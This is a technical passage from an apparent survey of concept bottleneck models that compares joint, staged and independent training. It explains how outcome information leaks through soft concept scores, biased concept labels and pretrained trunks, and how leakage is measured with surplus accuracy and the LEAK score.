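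An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that better concept predictions could explain roughly 2 of the 4.4 points. They trained independent models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Concept accuracy on the birds rose from 96.5% to 97.2%, and species accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0%, although no outcome gradient reached the concept head. If the whole gain came from better concepts, each tenth of a point in concept accuracy added about 0.7 points of species accuracy. At that rate, the 0.3-point improvement from joint training would add about 2 points. The rest of the 4.4 points could come from greater accuracy on the concepts that matter most, or from leakage. The experiment also shows that better training of the concept head alone can raise species accuracy as much as joint training did.

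The joint model's error also depends on the form of the concept predictions. In the joint bird model, f receives logits, which have no upper or lower limit. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which removed more than half of the joint model's advantage over the staged model. They suspect that converting logits to probabilities makes the network harder to train. The error would also rise if probabilities allowed less leakage than logits. Distinguishing these explanations would require a staged model that also passes probabilities.

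### Choosing λ

Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best outcome accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. On the knee data, they found little conflict between the two goals. On the bird data, lower values of λ gave lower outcome error, so this rule leads to reducing λ until concept accuracy visibly drops. Leakage can build up well before that point. In the earlier example of a severe knee with no spur, λ = 3 leaves the spur probability at 0.43, which still rounds to the correct answer, "no spur".

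The bird model with λ = 0.01 has an outcome error between those of the end-to-end network (λ = 0) and staged training (very large λ). That value was too low for the knee model. When Koh and colleagues used it as a control, the model's concepts matched the true findings so much less well that correcting them raised the error slightly. The total concept weight is only 0.1 for the ten knee findings, compared with about 1.1 for the birds, and the two tasks also use different loss functions.

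One practical difficulty is that changing λ also changes the size of the total loss, and with it the size of the training steps under some optimisers. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, train models to find defects in manufactured objects and divide the total by the sum of its weights:

( L_Y + λ Σ L_C ) / (1 + λk)

Here k is the number of concepts, and the sum runs over them. The division makes training runs with different values of λ easier to compare, and it does not move the minimum for a given λ.

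### When the concept labels are wrong

Noise in the concepts does not automatically make joint training better. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear model in which the outcome depends only on k concepts, and the concepts depend on d input variables. They compared the excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) of an independent bottleneck with that of an end-to-end model. With many training examples, the ratio of the two is at most

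( (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the outcome. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and σ_Y² = 1, the limit is 0.18 when σ_C² = 0.1 and 0.92 when σ_C² = 10. More concept noise therefore reduces the advantage of learning through concepts, but in this idealised setting it never turns it into a disadvantage.

Park and colleagues tested how label noise affects real networks. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, changed outcome labels at the same rate and trained models under all three schemes. They used the bird dataset and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 yes-or-no attributes. The table shows concept accuracy.

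| Labels corrupted | Birds, staged | Birds, joint | AwA2, staged | AwA2, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 70.1% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 67.6% | 77.3% | 65.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 57.3% | 75.3% | 57.4% |

Joint training preserved most of the model's outcome accuracy when concept labels were noisy. On AwA2 with 40% noise, the joint model's outcome accuracy fell from 88.8% to 81.7%, while the independent model's fell from 86.5% to 41.9%. But concept predictions became much less accurate under joint training than under staged training, which is evidence against the claim that outcome labels correct noisy concept labels. In this experiment, the outcome labels helped the model predict the animal despite poor concept predictions.

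The staged figures for the birds look better than they are, because Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of "yes" to "no" labels at about 1 to 9, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time. With 40% noise, the independent bird model, which has the same concept head as the staged one, identified only 4% of birds correctly. Its concepts had failed too, but anyone checking its outcome accuracy would notice. The joint AwA2 model still named the animal correctly four times in five, so the same check would give little warning that its concepts were close to guesswork. Park and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower for joint training, which may explain part of the difference between the schemes.

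### Warm-up schedules and added losses

A concept-only warm-up trains g on concept labels before joint training begins. This avoids training g on the outcome gradient early on, when f's weights are still random and that gradient is mostly noise. For the severe knee with no spur, a warm-up affects how long the score takes to rise, but not the value at which it settles. Suppose λ is 1, the warm-up leaves the spur logit at −4, f keeps its weight of 2, and each training step moves the logit by 0.01 times the gradient.

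| Joint training steps after the warm-up | Spur probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.53 |
| Many more | 0.60 |

A warm-up therefore protects the concepts only if the joint phase is short or uses a low learning rate. The concept loss reveals the drift early, rising from 0.02 to 0.12 after 100 steps, while the hard prediction stays correct for at least another 100. A developer can therefore stop joint training when the validation concept loss begins to rise. Starting the joint phase with a large λ and lowering it gradually also delays the drift, but if training continues long enough, the final λ determines where the score settles.

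A warm-up can also use a different task. Stropeni and colleagues first train the trunk to recognise the object in a photograph, which requires neither concept nor defect labels, and then fine-tune the trunk's last layers.

Other compromises add terms to the loss. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's coop-CBM has an extra head that predicts the outcome directly from the trunk's features during training. The final outcome head still receives only the concept predictions, so the bottleneck remains, but the extra head trains the shared layers on outcome labels. They also add a concept orthogonal loss. For each concept, it makes the features of two images more similar if the images share the concept's value and pushes the features towards a right angle if the images do not. The table shows their results on the birds.

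| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 93.2% |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6% | 93.9% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| End-to-end | 82.3% | none |

In these experiments, ordinary joint training reduced concept accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas Koh and colleagues had found a slight improvement. The orthogonal loss reversed most of this drop, raising the joint model's concept accuracy to 96.4%. It also raised the independent model's concept accuracy to 97.2%, so its benefit does not depend on joint training. When concepts are labelled by species, as in Koh and colleagues' work, all photographs of a species share the same concept values, so the orthogonal loss groups images by species even though it never uses the species labels.

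To check for leakage, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou rounded the full model's concept predictions to yes or no at test time. Species accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 84.0%, and they conclude that the model does not necessarily leak. The test rules out heavy reliance on small differences between probabilities, but it cannot detect outcome information in the pattern of wrong concept predictions, as when a model predicts a spur on severe knees that have none.

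A better concept loss can also raise outcome accuracy without any outcome gradient. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one designed to tolerate wrong labels. In staged models, outcome accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.1% on the birds, from 89.8% to 90.6% on AwA2 and from 29.7% to 32.5% on the face dataset CelebA. Measured concept accuracy hardly changed on any of them. The paper suggests that outcome accuracy rose because the new loss gives better estimates of uncertainty, which f can use. If so, f benefits from the exact values of the soft scores, and outcome accuracy alone cannot show whether those values reflect real uncertainty about the concepts or leaked information.

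### Later comparisons and pretrained trunks

Zhang and colleagues train only staged models, but they describe joint training as often the most accurate scheme. Later experiments mostly support this, though the size of the advantage varies. The table shows outcome accuracy in every row except the last, which shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). An AUROC of 1 means the model ranks every defective object above every sound one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

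| Data | Year | Joint | Staged | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2020 | 80.1% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Birds | 2023 | 80.1% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| AwA2 | 2023 | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Tumour tissue | 2023 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Industrial defects (AUROC) | 2025 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The 2023 figures come from Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, and the 2025 figures come from Stropeni and colleagues. Pretraining the trunk does not remove the gap, since Koh and colleagues used trunks pretrained on ImageNet. Outside the bird data, though, joint training beats staged training by less than 2 points of accuracy, or 0.02 in AUROC.

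The industrial result is weak evidence on training order because its concept labels can contain outcome information. Stropeni and colleagues had a vision-language model label the concepts, and they told it in the prompt whether each object was defective and what the defect was. A frozen concept head would also learn this outcome information from the labels, which could narrow the gap between the schemes.

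Joint training can approach end-to-end accuracy even when the trunk is frozen. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a trunk on each dataset, froze it and trained several concept models on top. Unlike in staged training, the concept layers above the trunk can still receive outcome gradients. On the bird dataset, an end-to-end model with the same trunk reached 74.9% accuracy.

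| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 73.8% | 80.9% |
| CREAM, which limits the concepts each species can depend on | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| Stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| Autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another | 67.0% | 94.2% |

The models rank in opposite orders on species accuracy and concept accuracy. They differ in architecture as well as training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the outcome gradient. But the joint CBM comes within about a point of the end-to-end model in species accuracy while getting nearly one concept in five wrong.

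Changing the outcome head can also raise accuracy. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 69.9% accuracy on the bird dataset for the staged baseline and 70.4% for the independent one. Its standard model with nested outcome heads reaches 73.2%, which is 3.3 points above the staged baseline. Koh and colleagues gained 4.4 points from joint training.

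## The case that a frozen concept head still leaks

Developers who choose staged training accept lower outcome accuracy on some tasks to get concept scores that outcome labels have not influenced. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that such scores can still contain a good deal of information about the outcome. Freezing the concept head stops the outcome loss from changing the scores, but it does not limit what the outcome head can learn from them.

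### Predicting odd and even from two absent digits

The main experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The outcome is whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts are "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concept labels are therefore "no" for every remaining image, and an outcome head that received only these true labels would be right 50% of the time.

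They trained a concept head on those labels, froze it, and then trained an outcome head on the two probabilities it produced. Each head was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The outcome head predicted parity correctly for 69% of the test images. The true concepts are the same for every image, so they contain no information about parity, and everything the outcome head learned from those probabilities is leakage.

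A concept head can fit these labels by predicting "no" for every image, but it gives some images a slightly higher probability than others. Mahinpei and colleagues compared these differences with each image's position along the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. The correlation with this position was −0.72 for the "four" score and −0.67 for the "five" score. Both scores therefore partly reflected this position, which happens to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

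The setup is extreme, because the concept head is trained without any positive examples of either concept. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the task both with and without the missing digits, which they describe as threes and fours. Without those digits, soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and rounded ones 50.5%. With all ten digits present, soft scores gave 64.2% and rounded ones 59.6%. A classifier given the true concepts could reach about 60% in that case, since they determine the parity of one image in five and the rest must be guessed. Soft scores had an advantage of about 17 points without the missing digits, and still about 5 points once the concept head had positive examples.

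### Distance from the decision boundary

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the leak geometrically. The last layer of a concept head computes a logit z = w·h + b, where h is the vector of features from the layers below, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The decision boundary is the set of points where z = 0 and the probability is 0.5. The sign of z gives the side of the boundary an input is on, and the absolute value of z divided by the length of w gives its distance from the boundary in feature space. A soft score therefore carries information about both the side and the distance, although only the side is part of the concept.

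A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let the input x be drawn uniformly from −2 to 2. The concept is "x is above 0" and the outcome is "x is above 1". Suppose the frozen concept head outputs the score ĉ = σ(3x), which matches the concept for every input when rounded to 0 or 1.

| x | True concept | Soft score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | no | 0.047 | no |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.818 | no |
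| 0.9 | yes | 0.937 | no |
| 1.1 | yes | 0.964 | yes |
| 1.5 | yes | 0.989 | yes |

An outcome head f that receives the true concept can reach at most 75% accuracy. For half the inputs the concept is "no", and the outcome is then always "no". For the other half the concept is "yes", and the outcome is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so f is right about half the time. With the soft score, f can reach 100% by predicting "yes" when ĉ is above σ(3) = 0.953. The outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept supplies 0.31 bits of this and the soft score supplies all of it, so 0.50 bits have leaked. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as accuracy above the best that true concepts allow, which here is 25 percentage points.

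The outcome did not influence this score. If the outcome were "x is above 0.5" or "x is above 1.7", f could recover it just as completely from the same frozen head by using a different threshold.

The concept loss does little to prevent leakage. When the input fully determines a concept, the loss is lowest at scores of exactly 0 and 1, which would leak nothing. Real networks don't reach those scores because their training and weights are finite, and the score rises gradually across the decision boundary. When the input leaves the concept in doubt, as a blurred x-ray might, even an ideal head has to give probabilities between 0 and 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem using two ideas from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Concept training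 pushes the scores towards being sufficient, but its loss has no term that makes them minimal.

How easily f can use the extra information depends on whether the scores are probabilities or logits. Suppose longer training steepens the example to σ(20x). The probabilities for inputs 0.9 and 1.1 then differ by about 0.000000015, which would be hard for a network to detect, while their logits are still far apart at 18 and 22. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar effect in a second synthetic task, with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts.

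| What the outcome head receives | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Frozen concept scores, passed through a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Frozen concept scores, unbounded | 95.9% |
| The two input features directly | 99.3% |

The concept head with unbounded scores identified the right concept for only 87.0% of test points, yet the outcome head built on it was far more accurate than perfect concepts would allow. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the concept scores, the data had almost the same layout as in the original input space. The head's outputs were labeled as concepts, but they were little more than a stretched and rotated copy of its input. A developer who saw accuracy drop only from 99.3% to 95.9% might conclude that the three concepts explain the outcome well. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against this reading because the accuracy also depends on choices such as the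 activation function and the learning rate.

### Four clouds of points

Lockhart and colleagues built two-dimensional datasets that separate leakage from a legitimate use of uncertainty. In the first, called Blobs, the points come from four round clouds.

| Height of the cloud's centre | Concept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| −2 | no | no |

Each concept value goes with both outcomes equally often, so the true concept does not help predict the outcome. A concept head learns a roughly horizontal boundary between the upper and lower clouds, so its soft score varies with height. Height separates all four clouds, so f can predict the outcome by dividing the score into four bands.

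NoConceptBlobs is a simpler version of the parity experiment, in which every point has the concept label "no". In AmbiguousBlobs and OverlappingBlobs, by contrast, uncertainty about the concept does carry information about the outcome. OverlappingBlobs places the "yes" and "no" clouds for one outcome on top of each other, so nobody could determine the concept for those points. An uncertain concept prediction is therefore good evidence for that outcome.

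Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to measure how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty alone. They ran the concept head many times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, then rounded each result to yes or no and averaged these votes. An input far from the decision boundary gets the same vote every time, regardless of its exact distance, so the average mostly reflects uncertainty about the concept. Their outcome head was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority outcome among the three most similar training examples. It needs no training, so a low score cannot be due to a badly trained network. The figures are outcome accuracies, averaged over 20 runs.

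| Dataset | Soft scores | Rounded scores | Averaged yes-or-no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| NoConceptBlobs | 98.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| AmbiguousBlobs | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| OverlappingBlobs | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

On the first two datasets, the whole advantage of soft scores disappears when f receives only votes, which fits the geometric explanation. On OverlappingBlobs, the head's uncertainty alone accounts for most of the advantage. This is still leakage by the information-theoretic definition, since the votes contain more information about the outcome than the true concept does. But Lockhart and colleagues want to keep it, because a score that reflects uncertainty about a bone spur is still a score about bone spurs. A remedy that removes all outcome information would remove this uncertainty too.

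The amount that leaks also depends on chance. On Blobs, accuracy with soft scores ranged from 64.2% to 96.2% across runs, although the data came from the same four clouds each time. A developer who finds little leakage in one frozen head cannot assume that the head from the next training run will leak as little.

### Concepts without meaning

If soft scores leak because they record position, they should leak even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again with parity as the outcome. They generated each concept by drawing a random plane through the space of pixel values and labelling the images on one side "yes". They then trained a staged model on these labels and compared it with an outcome head that received the concepts in yes-or-no form. Both columns are averages over ten runs.

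| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns grows from 3 points to 14 because each additional concept lets f locate the image along another direction. With 100 concepts, soft scores come within 7 points of the 99% that a network reaches from the pixels. A bird concept model with 112 attributes gives f a comparable number of directions.

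The 78% accuracy from meaningless concepts in the yes-or-no column is not leakage in the strict sense, because the concepts' true values already contain the information that predicts the outcome. But it undermines the inference that a set of concepts must be relevant because it predicts the outcome. The result probably comes partly from how Mahinpei and colleagues generated the planes. They took all the coefficients from between 0 and 1, so each concept is roughly a threshold on how much ink the digit uses. In this subset, the even digits, 0 and 6, tend to use more ink than 1 and 7.

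A more recent result shows the same weakness in models with large pretrained trunks. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined models whose concept head is a single linear layer on top of the trunk. Such models need no human concept labels. A vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, supplies a target number for each concept, and the linear layer learns to reproduce it. If h is the vector of trunk features, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f the weights of a linear outcome head, the prediction is

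ŷ = W_f W_c h

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the two stages together form an ordinary linear classifier on the trunk's features, even when they are trained in sequence. With enough concepts, f can undo W_c's transformation and recover almost any linear classifier on those features. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters in one test and with words from an article on Roman law in another. Accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 kinds of object, stayed above 85% in both.

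When they put a non-linear step inside the concept head, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on the same task by about 25 points, but a model with nonsense concepts still performed far above chance. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which trains concept layers with the help of an object detector, reports a theoretical analysis in which information can leak even through an untrained concept layer.

### What a frozen head does not reveal

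A frozen head can leak only the information already in its scores, whereas joint training can add information to them. Suppose the one-dimensional example gains a second input v, independent of x, and the outcome becomes "v is above 0". The frozen head's score, σ(3x), contains no information about v, so f can do no better than guessing. Joint training could change the head so that small differences between its scores encode v, just as the spur scores in the invented set of 100 knees encode severity. Every rounded concept would still be correct, and f could predict the outcome perfectly.

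Mahinpei and colleagues observed something close to this in an experiment that withheld one of three concepts. They drew three independent numbers and defined each concept as "this number is positive". The outcome was "at least two of the three are positive", and the model had concept units for only the first two. Those two concepts determine the outcome when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the third number, and f can do no better than chance. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%, and the best possible AUROC is 0.875. An outcome head trained on the true concepts reached that AUROC, while the full model reached 0.999.

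They trained this model jointly, so the experiment is evidence about joint training, not freezing. Each of the two units predicted its own concept with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but also predicted the withheld concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. The outcome loss had added information about the third number to units named after the other two. It could not have done this to a frozen head. A frozen head's scores might have revealed how large the first two numbers were, but their size is unrelated to the third, so f should have stayed near 0.875.

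The two kinds of leakage therefore have different causes. In joint training, the outcome loss adds information to the scores because that information helps predict the outcome. In staged training, the scores contain whatever concept training left in them, and f uses the part that happens to correlate with the outcome. That part can be large in high-dimensional data such as images, because most visible properties are correlated with one another. In the parity experiment, identifying the digits four and five did not require scores that separate odd from even.

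### Which claims for staged training survive

The central claim still holds. If the concept labels and the trunk are clean, no outcome label has changed the concept scores, and the head predicts each concept as well as the concept data allow. The same frozen head can still be used to predict several outcomes. In the one-concept knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues, staged training also leaked much less than joint training, judging by how much better each predicted the outcome than the true finding did.

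Staged training can still leak, so a common way of interpreting staged models is also wrong. When f relies heavily on a concept's soft score, it may be using the concept or position along the concept's axis. Neither outcome accuracy nor the weights in f can show which, so a large weight on "bone spur" does not prove that spurs matter for the grade.

Confirming a correct concept can still make the outcome prediction wrong, as it did for the mild knees in the invented set of 100. At x = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example, the model correctly predicts "no", but writing in 1 for the concept moves the score from 0.818 past the 0.953 threshold and changes the prediction to "yes". Confirming every concept this way would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%, a problem that independent training avoids.

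Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that the gap between soft scores and true concepts can be a sign that the concept set needs work. In their example, acidic grapefruit and small apples sell at a shop. About half of all grapefruit and half of all apples sell, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't predict sales, although soft versions of them might. An expert who looked into the gap could replace these concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly. Rounding the soft scores would hide the gap along with much of the leakage.

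### Concept labels that already contain the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the first stage never uses outcome information. In practice, this information can enter through the concept labels before the concept head is trained, so freezing the head afterwards doesn't remove it. A head trained on such labels learns to include outcome information in its concept predictions, even though it minimises only the concept loss.

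The bird dataset, CUB, is the clearest case. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the outcome, species, determines each concept label. CUB records which parts of the bird are visible in each image, but they used this record only when they tested corrections, not in training. An image therefore has a label for tail colour even if the tail is out of frame. The head can then get that label right only by inferring the species, or something close to it, from the rest of the bird.

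Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, isolated this effect with pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the outcome is the type of poker hand. In two versions of the dataset, many combinations of cards can make the same type of hand. In a third, each type always consists of the same three cards, so every straight flush is the two, three and four of hearts. Because the two of hearts appears in no other hand in that version, the labels "two of hearts" and "straight flush" are identical.

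The concept heads had accuracies above 99.9% in all three versions, but they differed in which pixels they used. In the varied versions, a method that traces predictions back to pixels placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts on the correct card. In the fixed version, most concepts also drew on other cards. The exceptions included the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appeared in more than one type of hand. Saliency methods have weaknesses, but this pattern is expected, because when two concepts always occur together, the training data doesn't show which part of the picture belongs to which concept.

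In the knee data, outcome information enters through the zeros that stand in for missing readings. A zero for "bone spur" can mean that a radiologist looked and found none, or that the reading is missing because the participant's grades stayed below 2 throughout the study. Two participants with identical x-rays at the first visit can therefore get different labels because one of them developed arthritis three years later.

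Annotators who know the diagnosis can cause the same problem without any rule. In the earlier invented set of 100 knees, 40 of the 50 severe knees and 10 of the 50 mild ones have a spur. If a radiologist knows each knee's grade and lets it sway her on doubtful images, she might mark a spur on 5 of the 10 severe knees that have none and miss 5 of the 10 spurs on mild knees.

| | Severe knees marked "spur" | Mild knees marked "spur" | Information about severity |
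|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.28 bits |
| Her labels | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.53 bits |

Her labels contain almost twice as much information about severity as real spurs do. A concept head that reproduced them exactly would have 100% concept accuracy, and any leakage score that treats the labels as the truth would be zero. Rounding its predictions would not help, because the error is in the yes-or-no values themselves.

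Labels taken from existing records can have the same bias. In CheXpert, one of the datasets that Furby and colleagues used, software extracted the labels for more than 223,000 training chest x-rays from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists usually know why the patient came in when they write these reports, and they describe the findings that support their conclusion. Panels of radiologists labelled the validation and test images directly. The problem was more obvious in the industrial study by Stropeni and colleagues, because the prompt for the labelling model stated what the defect was.

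### Outcome-blind annotation

The remedy is to collect concept labels from people who do not know the outcome. For the knee x-rays, a radiologist should see each image without the grade, the patient's history or anything from other visits, and in random order so that she cannot guess severity from the sequence. A different person should assign the grade, because if one radiologist records both in a single sitting, her opinion of the grade can influence her reading of the spur.

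Labels should also describe the individual image, and annotators should be able to answer "cannot tell". They then don't have to guess the tail colour of a bird whose tail is hidden, and training can skip the concept loss for that label. To reduce the noise in single labels, developers can ask several people about the same photograph and take the majority vote for that photograph rather than for the whole species. This costs more because each image needs several annotators.

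Even when annotators are blinded to the outcome label, experts may recognise the outcome in the image. An ornithologist who recognises a crow may mark its wings as black without looking at them, and a radiologist can often tell at a glance that a knee is badly worn. Developers can reduce this bias by showing annotators only the relevant part of the image, or by using annotators who can judge the concept but not the outcome, as was roughly the case with CUB's crowdworkers. To check for bias, developers can have a second group label a sample of the images with the outcome label shown. If this group's labels predict the outcome much better than the blinded group's, knowing the outcome affected the annotators, and older labels collected without blinding are suspect.

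### Trunks that have already learned the outcome

Outcome information can also enter through a pretrained trunk. A hospital that already has a network for grading arthritis might reuse its lower layers for the concept head because they process knee x-rays well. The staged procedure then starts from features that outcome labels have already shaped.

In the worst case, the old network has discarded everything except severity. The best spur prediction a concept head can make from its features is then the share of knees at each severity that have a spur, which is 0.8 for severe knees and 0.2 for mild ones in the set of 100. This score identifies the grade exactly, so it contains the full 1 bit of information about severity, compared with 0.28 bits for real spurs, even though no outcome gradient reached the concept layer. Rounding the score gives the correct spur label for 80 of the 100 knees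 but removes none of the leakage.

Real trunks keep information about much more than the outcome, and fine-tuning them on concept labels can restore some of what they lost. But concept training does not push the network to remove outcome features that help predict the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) makes the related point that concept labels constrain the head's outputs but do not determine how the features behind them are organised.

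Published experiments do not always rule out this route. Tapli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CUB for their bird models. If that fine-tuning used species labels, as is usual, the trunk had learned the outcome before concept training began. A similar concern applies to their result with random strings, which used ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet. If their trunk was pretrained on ImageNet in the standard way, it had already learned to separate those 100 classes.

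Koh and colleagues used trunks pretrained on ImageNet, which has no arthritis grades, so their knee models do not have this problem. Their bird models might, because dozens of ImageNet's classes are kinds of bird. Stropeni and colleagues first trained their trunk to recognise which object a photograph shows, which is safer because the type of object does not reveal whether it is defective.

A developer who wants the protection of staged training therefore needs to know which labels the trunk was trained on, and for which images. If that history is unknown, the developer can train a second concept head on a trunk that was never trained with outcome labels, then compare how well f predicts the outcome from each head. If the two heads are equally accurate on the concepts but f predicts the outcome much better from the first, the difference probably comes from the trunk.

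## How leakage is measured

Comparing how much two concept heads leak requires a measure other than concept accuracy. In the one-dimensional example (concept "x is above 0", outcome "x is above 1"), the frozen head's score classifies the concept correctly for every input, but it also completely determines the outcome. The area under the ROC curve, a finer measure of concept quality, is also perfect, because every input with the concept scores higher than every input without it.

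Parisini and colleagues observed the same problem in trained networks. They used three synthetic tasks in which the true concepts fully determine the outcome. TabularToy has seven numbers as input and three yes-or-no concepts, and the outcome is "yes" if at least two of the concepts are present. The other two, dSprites and 3dshapes, use computer-generated images of simple shapes. The researchers picked pairs of joint models with almost equal accuracy, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell short of that of an outcome head trained on true concepts.

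| Task | Scores | λ | Concept accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | logits | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | logits | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | logits | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
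| 3dshapes | probabilities | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both 3dshapes models predict essentially every concept and outcome correctly. When their outcome heads receive the true concept values instead of the predicted scores, one model keeps its accuracy and the other drops to about 33%, because its outcome head relies on details of the scores that the true values do not contain.

### Surplus accuracy

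The simplest measure of leakage is how much better a model predicts the outcome than the true concepts allow:

surplus = A(f(ĉ), y) − max over h of A(h(c), y)

Here A is accuracy on test data and h is any outcome head that receives the true concepts. The surplus in the one-dimensional example is 25 percentage points. The comparison of one-concept knee models with a concept oracle used the same idea, but with errors instead of accuracies.

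A positive surplus is good evidence of leakage, but a model can leak and still have a surplus of zero or less, because mistakes in its concept predictions can cancel the benefit. When Parisini and colleagues removed two of the five dSprites concepts, the remaining true concepts allowed 74.9% accuracy, while a joint model with λ = 10 reached 68.2%. That negative surplus is compatible with a model that leaks and also makes many concept errors.

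The result also depends on which outcome heads are allowed for h. In one version of 3dshapes, the outcome was a non-linear function of the concepts, but the model had a linear outcome head. The best linear head given true concepts reached 85.9%, while the joint model reached 99.8%, a surplus of 13.9 points. A flexible head could reach 100% from the same true concepts, which would make the surplus slightly negative. To find out whether the scores encode something that the model's own outcome head could not compute from the true concepts, a developer should compare heads of the same form.

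### The LEAK score

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* applies the same idea to subsets of the concepts. Its LEAK score starts from the concepts whose true values correlate least with the outcome, since accurate predictions from those are the most likely to indicate leakage.

1. Sort the k concepts by the correlation of their true values with the outcome, lowest first.
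2. Train a linear classifier to predict the outcome from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another from their predicted values.
3. Subtract the F1 score of the first classifier from that of the second to get gap_ℓ. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found, and 1 is perfect.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k and combine the gaps:

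LEAK = (1/(kZ)) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), where Z = 1 − the average F1 score from true concepts

Dividing by Z makes the highest possible LEAK score 1, which the one-dimensional example reaches. If the classifier given the true concept predicts "yes" whenever the concept is present, its F1 score is 0.67. A threshold on the soft score gives an F1 score of 1, so the gap is 0.33. Z is also 0.33, so LEAK is 1.

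On CelebA, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, an ordinary CBM had a LEAK score of 0.41. The concepts "big lips" and "bald" contributed most. All five models in the comparison had a positive gap even when the classifiers received all 39 attributes, so the models' concept scores contained information about gender that a linear classifier could not get from the true attributes.

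The same CBM scored only 0.10 on the bird data, but low scores there are hard to interpret. A "label-free" CBM, which learned its concepts from an image-and-text model instead of from human labels, scored 0.01. Its concept predictions were far worse than the ordinary CBM's (AUC 0.25 against 0.91), yet it identified species almost as well (F1 0.68 against 0.69). It probably relied on species information that had little to do with the named concepts. The LEAK score would not detect this, because the true bird attributes predict species so well that few models can beat them. The score also relies on linear classifiers, so it misses leaked information that only a non-linear outcome head can use.

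### Conditional information

A more direct question is how much the predicted concepts add about the outcome for someone who already knows the true ones. The conditional mutual information answers it:

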